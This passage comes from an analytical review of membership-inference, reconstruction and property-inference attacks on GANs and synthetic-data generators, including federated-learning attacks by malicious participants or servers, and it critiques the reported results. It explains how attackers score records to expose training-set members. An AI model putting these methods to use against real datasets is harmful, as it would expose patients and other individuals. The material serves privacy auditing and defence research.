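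The leak grew during training. In a separate test with photographs of ten people, the attack on DCGAN was 80% accurate after 100 epochs and 98% after 400. The leak also depended on the type of GAN. The attack on BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder, was 62% accurate on the faces and only 19% on CIFAR-10. BEGAN's images still looked good, so a GAN can produce good images without its discriminator memorizing the training set so thoroughly.

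The 100% figure is consistent with the argument from indirect access, because that argument concerns the generator, which this attack doesn't use.

### Building a substitute

The black-box attack tests the argument more directly. The attacker requests many synthetic images from the target generator and trains a new GAN, using them as the real records. The attacker then scores the candidates with the new GAN's discriminator and ranks them as before.

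If the target generator produces too many images close to its training records, the new discriminator learns to give high scores to images near those records. The new GAN never receives the original training set, so it can learn about the members only through the target generator.

On CIFAR-10 this attack was 37% accurate. Given 1,000 candidates, 100 of them members, the attacker would name 100 and be right about 37. The other 63 would be non-members, or 7% of the 900 non-members in the pool. The attacker could not be confident about most individual candidates, but did nearly four times as well as chance, so the generator had leaked information about its training images.

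The attacker did not need to know what kind of model the target was. Against a hybrid of DCGAN and a variational autoencoder, the same attack was 38% accurate on the faces, almost as good as against DCGAN itself, but only 20% accurate on CIFAR-10. Each attack used about 1.6 million synthetic images and took around 42 minutes on one graphics card.

Hayes and colleagues found that the candidates at the very top of the ranking were more likely to be members than those further down. An attacker who labels only the top fifth as members makes fewer guesses, but a larger share of them are correct.

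The advantage over random guessing shrank as the training set grew, and almost vanished when 90% of the candidates were members. This is partly because a random guess is then right 90% of the time, which leaves only ten percentage points to gain. Hayes and colleagues thought it unlikely that the larger training set had made the model leak less, because the white-box attack's accuracy stayed near 100%. That inference is weak, because a discriminator can memorize records that the generator learns little about.

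### What "over 80%" assumed

*LOGAN* reports in its introduction that its attacks reach 100% accuracy with white-box access and "over 80%" with black-box access. The black-box figure comes from a test on retina images in which the attacker already knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members. Without this knowledge, accuracy was 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Knowing some members sometimes helped on the other datasets too. When the attacker knew 20% of the members and no non-members, accuracy rose from 40% to nearly 60% on the faces but did not improve on CIFAR-10. An attacker may learn of some members from a leaked file or from people who say they took part, but knowing thousands of them is a much stronger assumption.

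The retina test has a more serious problem. The researchers trained the GAN on the images that showed moderate to severe eye disease, which made up 19.7% of the dataset. The random-guess rate of 20% implies that the members were all of these images and the non-members were all the others, which showed mild disease or none. A program that only recognized moderate to severe disease could therefore have scored well without detecting any trace of individual training images.

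With 30% of both groups, the attacker had roughly 5,200 examples of diseased eyes and 21,400 of healthy or mildly affected ones, enough to train an ordinary disease classifier without access to the GAN. The 81% result is therefore poor evidence that the GAN leaked information about individual patients. The results for the random samples of faces and CIFAR-10 images don't have this problem.

### Detecting generated records

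An attacker can usually find other people from the same population more easily than people known to be in the training data. In *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023) used records from such people as reference data. Their attack trains a new network, the detector, to distinguish the GAN's synthetic records from the reference records, then applies it to a real person's record. The more the record looks like the GAN's output rather than the reference data, the more strongly the attacker suspects that the GAN trained on it.

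A discriminator learns to separate training records from synthetic ones and scores the training records as real. The detector takes the discriminator's place in the attack but has no training records, so it identifies regions where records are more common in the generator's output than in the population.

The researchers proved that this is the best possible attack under a simple model of the generator. Suppose that the generator sometimes draws a new record from the population and sometimes replays a training record. Let $P$ be the population's distribution, $T$ the distribution that picks a training record at random, and $\beta$ the share of new records. The generator's distribution is then

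$$G(x) = \beta P(x) + (1-\beta)\,T(x)$$

A perfect detector gives a record the score

$$\frac{G(x)}{G(x)+P(x)}$$

This score rises with $G(x)/P(x)$, which equals $\beta + (1-\beta)\,T(x)/P(x)$. Unless $\beta = 1$, the score therefore ranks people in the same order as $T(x)/P(x)$, the ratio that best separates members from non-members. No other attack in this setting can have a higher true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate.

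For example, a training set might contain 1,000 records from a population of a million equally common ones. If the generator replays a training record 10% of the time, the perfect detector gives members a score of 0.99 and non-members 0.47. A threshold between those scores separates members from non-members without error.

Real generators rarely behave like this. Olagoke and colleagues generated at least a million synthetic genomes from their GANs and found no exact copies of training records. They think the theorem explains why the detector beats guessing, and that much better attacks probably exist.

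### Tests on genomes and images

The researchers first attacked GANs trained on genetic data from two databases, 1000 Genomes and dbGaP. Each record listed a person's variants at 805, 5,000 or 10,000 positions in the genome. For 1000 Genomes, the GAN trained on 3,000 people and the detector had 2,008 others as reference data. For dbGaP, the numbers were 6,500 and 5,508. They repeated each experiment 11 times with new samples of people.

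An augmented version of the detector also received distances to synthetic and reference records and an estimate of the density of both kinds of record around the person. The table shows true-positive rates, for which random guessing would give 1% and 0.1%.

| GAN and data | Detector, at 1% false positives | Augmented, at 1% | Detector, at 0.1% | Augmented, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes, 805 positions | 1.89% | 5.31% | 0.19% | 1.16% |
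| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes, 5,000 positions | 1.52% | 2.00% | 0.33% | 0.26% |
| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes, 10,000 positions | 1.38% | 1.72% | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Wasserstein GAN, dbGaP, 805 positions | 2.59% | 2.40% | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| Wasserstein GAN, dbGaP, 5,000 positions | 2.95% | 6.40% | 0.37% | 1.32% |
| Wasserstein GAN, dbGaP, 10,000 positions | 3.26% | 6.07% | 0.67% | 1.6% |

The best results at a 0.1% false-positive rate are more than ten times the random baseline. But each test included only 1,000 people, so that rate allows at most one false positive, and the results at 1% are more reliable. If half the test group were members, a true-positive rate of 6.07% at the 1% level would mean identifying about 30 of 500 members while wrongly flagging five non-members.

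Adding positions made the attack weaker in the 1000 Genomes rows and generally stronger in the dbGaP rows. The two sets of rows differ in both GAN type and database, so the table doesn't show which caused the contrast.

The GANs trained on images leaked less. The researchers trained BigGAN, DCGAN and two other GANs on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave the detectors 9,000 reference images. The detectors' AUC was barely above 0.5. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector identified 2.2% of BigGAN's training images and 1.4% of DCGAN's.

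Olagoke and colleagues report true-positive rates on images of two to six times the random baseline when false positives are rare. One distance-based attack reached six times the baseline at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but its results were almost identical for all four GANs, so it may be detecting chance differences between the test images rather than leakage from the generators.

Hayes and colleagues had tried much the same idea in *LOGAN*. They trained a network to separate synthetic images from known non-members, without using any known members, and it did no better than guessing on either the faces or CIFAR-10. The newer study's detectors were also close to chance on CIFAR-10 on average. That study also measured performance at low false-positive rates and found a clearer leak on genomes.

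### Whether GANs leak less

Olagoke and colleagues concluded that black-box attacks on GANs reveal less than white-box attacks on their discriminators, and less than attacks on diffusion models and variational autoencoders revealed in earlier studies. They did not determine whether GANs are really more private or attackers need better methods.

Their summary of *LOGAN* makes its black-box attack look weaker than it was. They report a true-positive rate of 37% on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 20%, less than twice the baseline. The set-up in *LOGAN* implies a false-positive rate of about 7%, so the attack flagged members at more than five times the rate at which it flagged non-members.

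That is still much better than the newer detectors did against DCGAN on the same collection of images, where they found about 10% of members at a 10% false-positive rate. The amount of training data is a likely reason, since the DCGAN in *LOGAN* trained on 6,000 images for 400 epochs, while the newer one had 50,000 images. The lower leakage in 2023 may therefore not mean that GANs leak little when trained on smaller datasets.

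### A shared classifier as a discriminator

In the attacks described so far, the attacker begins after the data holder has finished training. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, studied an attacker who takes part in the training. They examined collaborative learning, in which several participants train one classifier without pooling their data. The participants take turns downloading the shared weights, training on their own records and uploading some or all of the resulting weight changes.

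Suppose one participant, the victim, has photographs of Alice, and the attacker has none. The attacker secretly trains a generator to produce images that the shared classifier gives a high score for "Alice". The classifier then acts as a discriminator, and the victim keeps improving it by training it on real photographs.

Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's reactions without having seen the face. They stress that the generator "never sees the actual training set". Vendors use almost the same words to reassure customers, but this attack extracts information about the training set indirectly, through the discriminator's responses.

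The attacker then makes the victim reveal more by labeling the generated pictures of Alice as some other class, training the classifier on them and uploading the result. This makes the classifier worse at telling Alice from the false class. When the victim next trains on the real photographs, the classifier has to learn finer details of Alice's face to tell the photographs from the fakes. The attacker downloads the improved classifier and uses those details to improve the generator.

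This works partly because a standard classifier, like a discriminator, gets almost no gradient from a record it already recognizes confidently. The mislabelled pictures make the classifier less sure of the real photographs, so training on those photographs produces larger gradients again.

In one test, the victim had handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The attacker obtained recognizable images of the victim's digits, even when both participants exchanged only 10% of the weights. In another test, 40 participants each had photographs of one person. The attacker had no data, but its generator still produced recognizable likenesses. After 50 epochs, the active attack produced visibly clearer digits than a passive version that left out the mislabelled pictures.

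### A typical image and a person's record

The researchers judged these images by eye and did not test whether the attacker could identify particular training records. The attack recovers what a class looks like, so whether it exposes anyone depends on who is in the class.

In the digit data, one class contains thousands of handwritten 3s by many different writers. A typical 3 reveals the shape of the digit, and it would hardly change if one writer's example were left out. The shape is therefore a fact about a population, even though the attacker had no examples of that digit.

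The face data had 40 classes, each with ten photographs of one person, so a typical member of a class looks like that person. The generated face can therefore reveal what the person looks like without matching any single photograph.

Comparing models trained with and without one record can miss this kind of exposure, as it did for the patient whose record appeared 50 times. If the victim removes one of ten photographs of Alice, the classifier still learns her face from the other nine. Measuring Alice's exposure requires a comparison with a model trained without any of the ten.

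Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. In their medical example, the generator produces patients who don't exist. The attacker may learn nothing of interest if the victim's device holds ordinary records, but if every generated patient has cancer, the attacker learns something about the people whose records are on the device without recovering any of those records.

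### The dispute over differential privacy

Hitaj and colleagues claim that record-level differential privacy is ineffective against their attack, no matter how the participants implement it. They argue that as long as the classifier learns to recognize a class, a generator can learn to produce examples of it. They add that the attack doesn't violate differential privacy, which limits what an attacker can learn from the presence of one record. A likeness drawn from many records can stay within that limit.

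They concede that protecting all of a person's records together would answer their objection. They write that differential privacy at the level of a user or device would prevent the attack, although they did not know how to build a practical system with it.

Record-level privacy also gives small groups of records some protection. If we ignore $\delta$, a guarantee with $\varepsilon$ for one record gives a guarantee with $10\varepsilon$ for ten. If the record-level $\varepsilon$ is 1, the guarantee for Alice's ten photographs has an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which is practically useless, but lowering the record-level $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 gives all ten an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which is strong. The claim that record-level privacy is ineffective is therefore most convincing when a person contributes many records or $\varepsilon$ is large.

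The experiments are inconclusive because the noise in the successful attacks was extremely weak. The participants used an $\varepsilon$ of 10 or 100 for each shared parameter, and the privacy loss adds up over all the parameters and rounds. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows the odds of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000. When the researchers reduced $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 per parameter, the attack failed, but the classifier also learned nothing. They did not test a system with both a small total $\varepsilon$ and a useful classifier.

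Using differential privacy to protect whole people, rather than single records, can make a model less useful. In *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024) tested this protection against a different attack, in which a server tries to find out which participants trained a classifier on a given person's data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 22 per person, the attack's accuracy fell by 36% and the classifier's usefulness by 20%. An $\varepsilon$ that large gives almost no formal guarantee, so the protection they measured applies only to the attack they ran.

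### From taking turns to federated learning

In the usual form of federated learning, the participants train in parallel and a server averages their updates, which could dilute the effect of the attacker's mislabelled pictures. *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (Huang, Lei and Xiang, 2023) adapts the attack to this setting and reports that it still worked with simple averaging and with three newer training methods.

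Encrypting the individual updates doesn't prevent the attack, as both Huang and colleagues and Hitaj and colleagues point out. The attacker needs only the combined classifier, which every participant receives.

A malicious server has more information, because it may see each participant's update before averaging. A method called mGAN-AI exploits this. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes how its discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, to recognize an image's category and to recognize which participant it came from. The last task steers the generator towards one chosen participant's data. Huang and colleagues note that the server must be able to read the individual updates, and that the method works only when the images it reconstructs are very similar across participants.

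### How hard the attacks are in practice

Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks, eight by the server and one by a participant, under more realistic conditions. Many of the server's attacks can reconstruct an image from the gradient of a single training step. When the server instead received the result of many steps on different batches, as it does in ordinary federated learning, most of the reconstructions became unrecognizable.

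The participant used the attack by Hitaj and colleagues. With ten participants, the attack produced clear handwritten 3s after three rounds of training. With 100 participants, the digits were worse but still recognizable. The attack failed on CIFAR-10's colour photographs, although Zhu and colleagues had not tuned it for those images.

They also consider the attack unrealistic because it needs an extra output in the shared classifier for the false class, and an ordinary participant can't add one. This objection applies to the original experiments but not to the version by Huang and colleagues, in which the attacker puts the fakes into an existing class that the attacker is entitled to use, so the classifier's structure doesn't change.

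Two of the server's attacks used a generator to reconstruct images. One of them, GGL, starts with a generator already trained on similar images and searches for a latent vector whose image would produce an update close to the participant's. It produced some convincing pictures, which improved when each participant had more data, even though more data should have made the attack harder. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the generator with an untrained one, the attack failed, so the pictures had come mostly from the generator's earlier training. A realistic reconstruction therefore does not prove a leak unless it depends on the victim's data.

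The results are less uniform than the abstract's conclusion that none of the attacks can effectively breach private data in realistic conditions, even without defences. An attack called Robbing the Fed, which doesn't use a GAN, recovered high-quality images even with large batches and several rounds of local training. For this the server had to insert an extra module into the shared model, and with it the model failed to learn its task properly. Participants might notice that failure, but perhaps only after their images had leaked.

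### When participants train a GAN together

The victims in these studies were training a classifier. If participants train a GAN together, the shared model may already include a discriminator. What leaks then depends on which parts of the GAN each participant shares.

If the participants share and average their discriminators, each has the white-box access that *LOGAN* assumed. A curious participant could score candidate records with the shared discriminator after every round. A high score would suggest that someone had trained on the record, without showing who. A server that receives the discriminators separately could compare their scores for a record and might find out whose data contained the record.

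Participants can instead keep their discriminators and send only slopes at synthetic records, as in the federated version of GS-WGAN. This removes the easiest attack, but slopes can reveal a great deal. Suppose the toy GAN's critic is on a hospital's computer and its generator is on a server. Both weights start at zero, and the server supplies the synthetic records for the critic's first update. After that update the slope is

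$$w = 0.1\,(\bar{x} - \bar{z})$$

The server knows $\bar{z}$, the average of its own synthetic records, and receives $w$ from the hospital. If the synthetic records average 0.1 and the slope is 0.03, the server can calculate that the real records in the batch average $0.03/0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4$. If the batch contains only one patient, the server has recovered that patient's record exactly, although the record never left the hospital.

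Larger batches make individual patients harder to identify because the server receives only an average. If the critic also trains on five different batches before it sends a slope, the server receives a weighted mixture of five averages, which it can't separate without more information. A real discriminator makes the calculation even harder, for much the same reason that most of the server's attacks failed in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. But a server that already knows every other record in the batch can still subtract them from the toy GAN's total and obtain the remaining one.

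## Attacks that use only the generator or its synthetic data

Most data holders discard the discriminator after training and release the generator or a synthetic dataset. The attacker then has no network that took the real records as input, and has to look for traces of them in the generator's output. *LOGAN* did this by training a second GAN on that output. Other attacks score how closely the generator can reproduce a person's record, how many synthetic records fall near it, or how dense the synthetic data are around it compared with reference data.

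### How closely the generator can reproduce a record

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, sorted attacks on GANs by what the attacker can use. (Chen and one of the colleagues, Fritz, also developed GS-WGAN.) Their own attack looks for the synthetic record closest to the target person's record and treats a small distance as a sign of membership. The search depends on the attacker's access:

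- **Synthetic records only.** The attacker collects a number of them and picks the closest.
- **Latent vectors too.** The attacker chooses a latent vector, sees which record it produces and adjusts it to get closer.
- **The generator's weights.** The attacker can calculate which change to the latent vector would bring the output closer, so the search is faster and more accurate.
- **The discriminator as well.** The attacker can simply read the discriminator's score, as in *LOGAN*.

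When the attacker can choose latent vectors, the score is the reconstruction error

$$\text{error}(x) = \min_z L(x, G(z))$$

where $L$ is a distance. For patient and location data, Chen and colleagues used the squared difference. For faces they added a measure of visual similarity and a penalty on latent vectors that the generator would rarely receive. Webster and colleagues had already used this kind of search to compare the median errors of two groups, but here it serves to judge one record at a time.

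The attack assumes that a record is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce something like it. This is only partly true, because a generator that had learned the population perfectly and memorized no individual records would still produce many records close to a typical non-member.

### Calibrating against a reference generator

Any generator can easily reproduce a face in even light against a plain background, but a face with an unusual hat and a busy background is hard to reproduce, even for a generator trained on it. The raw error therefore partly measures how complicated an image is.

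To correct for this, Chen and colleagues train a reference generator on similar data that exclude the target's training set, and subtract its error:

$$\text{calibrated error}(x) = \text{error}_{\text{target}}(x) - \text{error}_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

An easy image has a low error with both the target and reference generators, so the difference between the two errors is near zero. A complicated image from the target's training set has a high error with both, but a lower one with the target. The reference generator doesn't need the same design as the target or data from the same source. To attack face generators without access to their weights, the researchers used a reference generator trained on a different collection of faces.

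The table gives the AUC of the calibrated attack on generators trained on 20,000 celebrity faces. The last row shows earlier attacks that use the discriminator or, for the variational autoencoder (VAE), the whole model.

| Attacker has | PGGAN | Wasserstein GAN | DCGAN | VAE-GAN hybrid | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Latent vectors too | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
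| The generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Discriminator or whole model | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The VAE and the hybrid compare their output directly with real faces during training. Once the attacker had the weights, these two leaked the most, although the hybrid produced the least realistic images of the four models with a discriminator. This is some of the best evidence that giving the generator only indirect access to the training data reduces leakage. Some leakage remains, since the AUC for two of the three pure GANs was well above 0.5.

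The training set contained every photograph of some celebrities and no photographs of the others. This made the test easier, because the attack could succeed by recognizing a person instead of a particular photograph. Picking photographs at random instead of by person lowered the AUC of the uncalibrated attack on PGGAN's weights from 0.59 to 0.54.

Calibration improved the attack in all but a few of the paper's detailed results, although the paper claims it helped in every case. Against the weights of MedGAN, a GAN for patient records, calibration lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.96 when the training set had 64 patients. It usually helped with larger training sets.

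### Results by training-set size

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with training sets of different sizes. Besides the faces, they used hospital records from intensive care patients (1,071 yes-or-no entries per patient) and the movements of Instagram users around New York. The table gives the AUC for an attacker who has only synthetic records and doesn't calibrate.

| Training records | 64 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | Largest set |
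|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, PGGAN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 (20,000) |
| Faces, Wasserstein GAN | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 (20,000) |
| Patients, Wasserstein GAN | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 (8,192) |
| Patients, MedGAN | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 (8,192) |
| Locations, Wasserstein GAN | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 (10,000) |

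When trained on a few hundred records, most of these GANs exposed nearly everyone in their training data. The training-set size at which an attack stops working depends on the attack as well as the GAN. For 2,048 Instagram users, calibration raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.72, so a data holder who tested only raw distances would have concluded that the release was nearly safe.

The researchers warn that membership is "highly likely to be compromised" when a GAN trains on fewer than 10,000 records. Their MedGAN results don't support such a general rule, because the attack did little better than guessing when the training set had 512 or more patients. But a few patients can be fully exposed even when the AUC is near 0.5, and the study doesn't report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, which could reveal them.

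Collecting more synthetic records helped the attacker only a little. Against the PGGAN trained on 20,000 faces, the AUC rose from 0.51 with 64 synthetic images to 0.55 with 100,000.

The attack in *An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* also needs the generator's weights. The attacker uses these weights and synthetic records to train an autoencoder that separates members from non-members.

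### Counting nearby synthetic records

A single close match can be a coincidence, so Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau proposed in 2019 to count matches instead. Their Monte Carlo attack draws $n$ synthetic records $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and computes the share that lies within a radius $r$ of the target:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,d(x, s_i) \le r\,\right]$$

The attacker must choose a radius that is neither so small that nearly every count is zero nor so large that the counts include much of the dataset. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes one option, which is to use the median of the distances from each candidate to its closest synthetic record.

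In the *GAN-Leaks* comparison on 20,000 faces, the Monte Carlo attack had an AUC of 0.52 against PGGAN, slightly below the calibrated distance's 0.54. Like the raw distance, the attack's count doesn't account for how many records one would expect near the target anyway.

### A crowded region and a sparse one

Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 synthetic patient records, and the attacker has 1,000 reference records that were not in the training data. The training data included Boris, who has a rare combination of age and blood values, but not Anna, whose combination is common.

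| | Anna (non-member) | Boris (member) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the closest synthetic patient | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic patients within distance 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Distance to the closest reference patient | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reference patients within distance 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Synthetic distance minus reference distance | 0 | −0.4 |
| Synthetic count divided by reference count | 1 | 5 |

The raw distance and the raw count both suggest that Anna is the likelier training member, but only because her record is in a crowded part of the data. Comparing with reference patients reverses the ranking, because synthetic patients are exactly as common as real ones around Anna but five times as common as real ones around Boris.

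The ratio for Boris is suggestive but not strong evidence. Five of the six patients near him are synthetic, but if synthetic and reference patients were equally common there, at least five would still be synthetic about 11% of the time. Traces are clearest in sparse regions, where there are also the fewest reference records to compare against.

### Density comparison

Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, turned this comparison into an attack called DOMIAS. Its score is

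$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\hat{p}_S(x)}{\hat{p}_R(x)}$$

where $\hat{p}_S$ and $\hat{p}_R$ are estimates of how densely synthetic and reference records are packed around $x$. One way to make such an estimate is to put a small bell-shaped bump on every record and average the bumps (a kernel density estimate).

If the densities are exact, their ratio doesn't depend on the units. If the hospital records weight in grams instead of kilograms, both densities fall by a factor of 1,000 and the ratio stays the same, but distances between patients change greatly. A perfect version of the detector that Olagoke and colleagues trained would rank people in the same order as the ratio does, because its score rises with the ratio.

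On Californian housing data, DOMIAS consistently outperformed *LOGAN*, the Monte Carlo attack and the attacks from *GAN-Leaks*. All the attacks worked better when the generator had fewer training records or trained for longer. But the generator was TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tabular data, so this comparison doesn't measure how much a GAN leaks.

### Adding the target to the reference data

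A later attack, Gen-LRA, examines the synthetic records around the target. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, estimate the density of the reference data twice, once with the target's record added and once without. The score is the improvement in how well the estimate fits the $k$ synthetic records $s_1, \dots, s_k$ closest to the target, normally ten:

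$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{with } x}(s_i)}{\hat{p}_{\text{without } x}(s_i)}$$

Suppose there are 99 reference records. At a synthetic record close to Boris, their estimated density is 0.01, and the bump for Boris's record has a height of 0.3. Adding Boris's record raises the density there by 29%, to $(99 \times 0.01 + 0.3)/100 = 0.0129$. Around Anna, the reference density might already be 0.3, so adding a bump of height 0.3 would leave it unchanged.

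Gen-LRA's advantage over DOMIAS is that it combines evidence from several nearby synthetic records. Ward and colleagues argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis, because it checks only whether synthetic records are unusually dense at the target, whereas Gen-LRA measures the target's influence. This overstates the difference, because Gen-LRA measures influence on the attacker's density estimate, not on the generator. A non-member who closely resembles a member would therefore get nearly the same score as that member.

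In one simulation, researchers drew 500 training records with 40 columns from a normal distribution. They then made 500 synthetic records, half of them new draws from the same distribution and half noisy copies of random training records. With little noise, DOMIAS, the nearest-record attack and a one-neighbour version of Gen-LRA all identified about 40% of members without wrongly flagging any non-members. That is practically the maximum, because some training records were copied more than once and the 250 copies covered only about 39% of them. With more noise, no single synthetic record was a reliable copy, and the ten-neighbour version of Gen-LRA did best. With a lot of noise, every attack failed.

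### How GANs compare with other generators

Ward and colleagues also ran nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets, which nine types of generator had produced from 35 public datasets. The attackers had only the synthetic data and some reference records. Gen-LRA had the best AUC in 38.6% of the runs, and the next-best attack did in 16.0%. The leaks Gen-LRA found were still modest. In the 100 runs where it did best, its AUC averaged 0.59, and it found about 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

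In the highest-scoring runs, the average AUC was about 0.59 for CTGAN, 0.57 for AdsGAN (a GAN designed to avoid imitating its training data too closely) and 0.60 for two diffusion models, so CTGAN's worst cases were about as bad as those of the other models. These averages don't show how often such cases occur.

Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of typical results in *Synth-MIA*, a software package with 13 attacks. They tested nine generators on 48 datasets and kept the best attack's result for each synthetic dataset.

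| Generator | Type | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN ($\varepsilon = 1$) | GAN designed for differential privacy | 0.536 | 3.8% |
| Normalizing flow | Reversible transformation of noise | 0.538 | 3.7% |
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.544 | 3.9% |
| AdsGAN | GAN | 0.546 | 4.1% |
| Tab-DDPM | Diffusion | 0.548 | 3.9% |
| TVAE | Variational autoencoder | 0.551 | 4.4% |
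| ARF | Decision trees | 0.564 | 4.8% |
| TabSyn | Diffusion on compressed records | 0.569 | 5.8% |
| RealTabFormer | Transformer, as in language models | 0.594 | 7.2% |

The GANs leaked less than TabSyn and RealTabFormer, but about as much as the normalizing flow and Tab-DDPM, which train directly on the records. Their low leakage is therefore weak evidence that a GAN generator's indirect access to the records protects them. Data quality may explain more of the differences in leakage, since generators that imitated the data better also tended to leak more.

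Picking the best attack after seeing the results inflates all these numbers. If ten independent attacks were only guessing, the best would average an AUC of about 0.52 on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. With 400 members and 50 non-members, the split the study's method leaves from a 500-row dataset, it would average about 0.57. Real attacks are not independent, so the inflation is smaller, but some of the differences from 0.5 in the table may be noise.

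For the same reason, the paper's claim that some members are perfectly detectable is too strong. It rests on the best attack ranking, on average, between 2% and 5% of members above every non-member in the test. The test had only 50 non-members, so a single attack that guesses at random would rank about 2% of members above all of them.

Smaller training sets again tended to leak more, although the correlation was weak ($r = -0.24$). Releasing two or three times as many synthetic records made a statistically significant but small difference.

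### Combining attacks

An attacker can combine several attacks if none is always best. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on 57 datasets and nine generators. The most successful attack, DPI, had the best AUC in only 16.2% of the runs. DPI takes the synthetic and reference records closest to the target and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of reference ones, much like the ratio for Anna and Boris.

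Different attacks also accused different people. On data from TabSyn, many pairs of attacks disagreed about 20–40% of the records.

The researchers combined the attacks using a simple average of their scores, a weighted average and a majority vote. The majority vote had an average AUC rank of 3.7 among all eleven methods, compared with 5.5 for DPI. The weighted average did about as well, but it had some advantage because its weights came from the attacks' success in the same benchmark. Combining attacks mostly protected the attacker from choosing a bad one, and each combination was the best method less often than DPI was.

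Gen-LRA's average rank in this study was 6.5, worse than DOMIAS's 6.0, although Gen-LRA had easily beaten DOMIAS in its own benchmark. The research teams overlap and many of the generators are the same, so the ranking must depend heavily on the datasets and test details. A data holder who runs one attack and finds no leak therefore learns little about whether other attacks would find one.

### A clinical study that found little leakage

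Zhumagambetov and colleagues tested four generators of intensive care records: a GAN called GHOSTS, a language model, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model. The training records came from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database, and each contained nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, at 288 time points. The largest training set had about 21,000 hospital stays, and each generator produced 20,000 synthetic ones.

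When the generators were trained on more than 500 records, no attack on the measurements did better than guessing against any of them. Several attacks worked when the training sets were very small, and the diffusion model was the most vulnerable. Reference data from other American hospitals were as useful to the attacker as data from the same source, so an attacker doesn't need inside access to get useful reference data.

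The paper's title calls such models "privacy preserving", which claims more than the results show. As a check, the researchers gave the attacks the real training data in place of synthetic data, which should let any working attack find the members easily. But the neural-network version of DOMIAS and an attack adapted from *LOGAN* failed on the measurements when there were more than 250 records, so their failure on synthetic data is not evidence of safety. The calibrated distance attack passed the check with smaller training sets but fell to chance at 16,000 records.

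The main results are also averages over all patients and don't include true-positive rates at very low false-positive rates. No attacker had the generator's weights. The study is good evidence that these attacks can't identify typical patients from the synthetic data, but a few unusual patients could still be exposed.

The threshold of 500 records doesn't apply to other kinds of data. In *GAN-Leaks*, the calibrated attack on a Wasserstein GAN trained on 2,048 intensive care patients had an AUC of 0.84 using only synthetic records. That study used yes-or-no entries from an older version of the database, and a different GAN.

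### Learning about the whole dataset

In property inference, an attacker works out a fact about the training data as a whole that the data holder didn't intend to reveal, such as the share of a clinic's patients who have HIV. The attacker can estimate that share by counting the cases in the synthetic data. If the synthetic data has no column for the property, the attacker can train many GANs on datasets with known shares, learn how their outputs differ, and compare the target GAN's output with theirs.

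This leak is about the dataset and needn't expose any one person. If 3,000 of 10,000 training records have the property, removing one of those 3,000 changes the share from 30% to 29.993%, which nobody could detect in the GAN's output. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this kind of inference, because it limits the effect of single records. The result can still harm the clinic, or its patients as a group.

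In small datasets, each person has a larger effect on the share itself. If 6 of 20 patients have the property, removing one of the six lowers the share from 30% to 26%.

A badly designed membership test, such as *LOGAN*'s test on retinal images, can make one kind of leak look like the other. Members and non-members need to come from the same population, which a random split ensures.

### Tracing a leak back to the feedback

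When an attack succeeds on a random split by more than chance can explain, information about the training records must have reached the release. It may have come through the discriminator, through preprocessing (CTGAN, for example, uses the real table's categories and scaling), or through the choice among saved versions of the generator, and the attack's result can't be used to distinguish these routes.

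The face experiments in *GAN-Leaks* come closer to isolating the effect of the discriminator's feedback. Images have no list of categories and their pixel values have a fixed range, so neither reveals anything about the training photographs. The Wasserstein GAN's generator loss also contains no real faces. Yet with 512 training photographs, an attacker with only synthetic images reached an AUC of 0.97. Choosing among saved versions of a generator could hardly explain so large an effect, so the discriminator's feedback must have carried most of the information, which contradicts the premise of "no input, no information".

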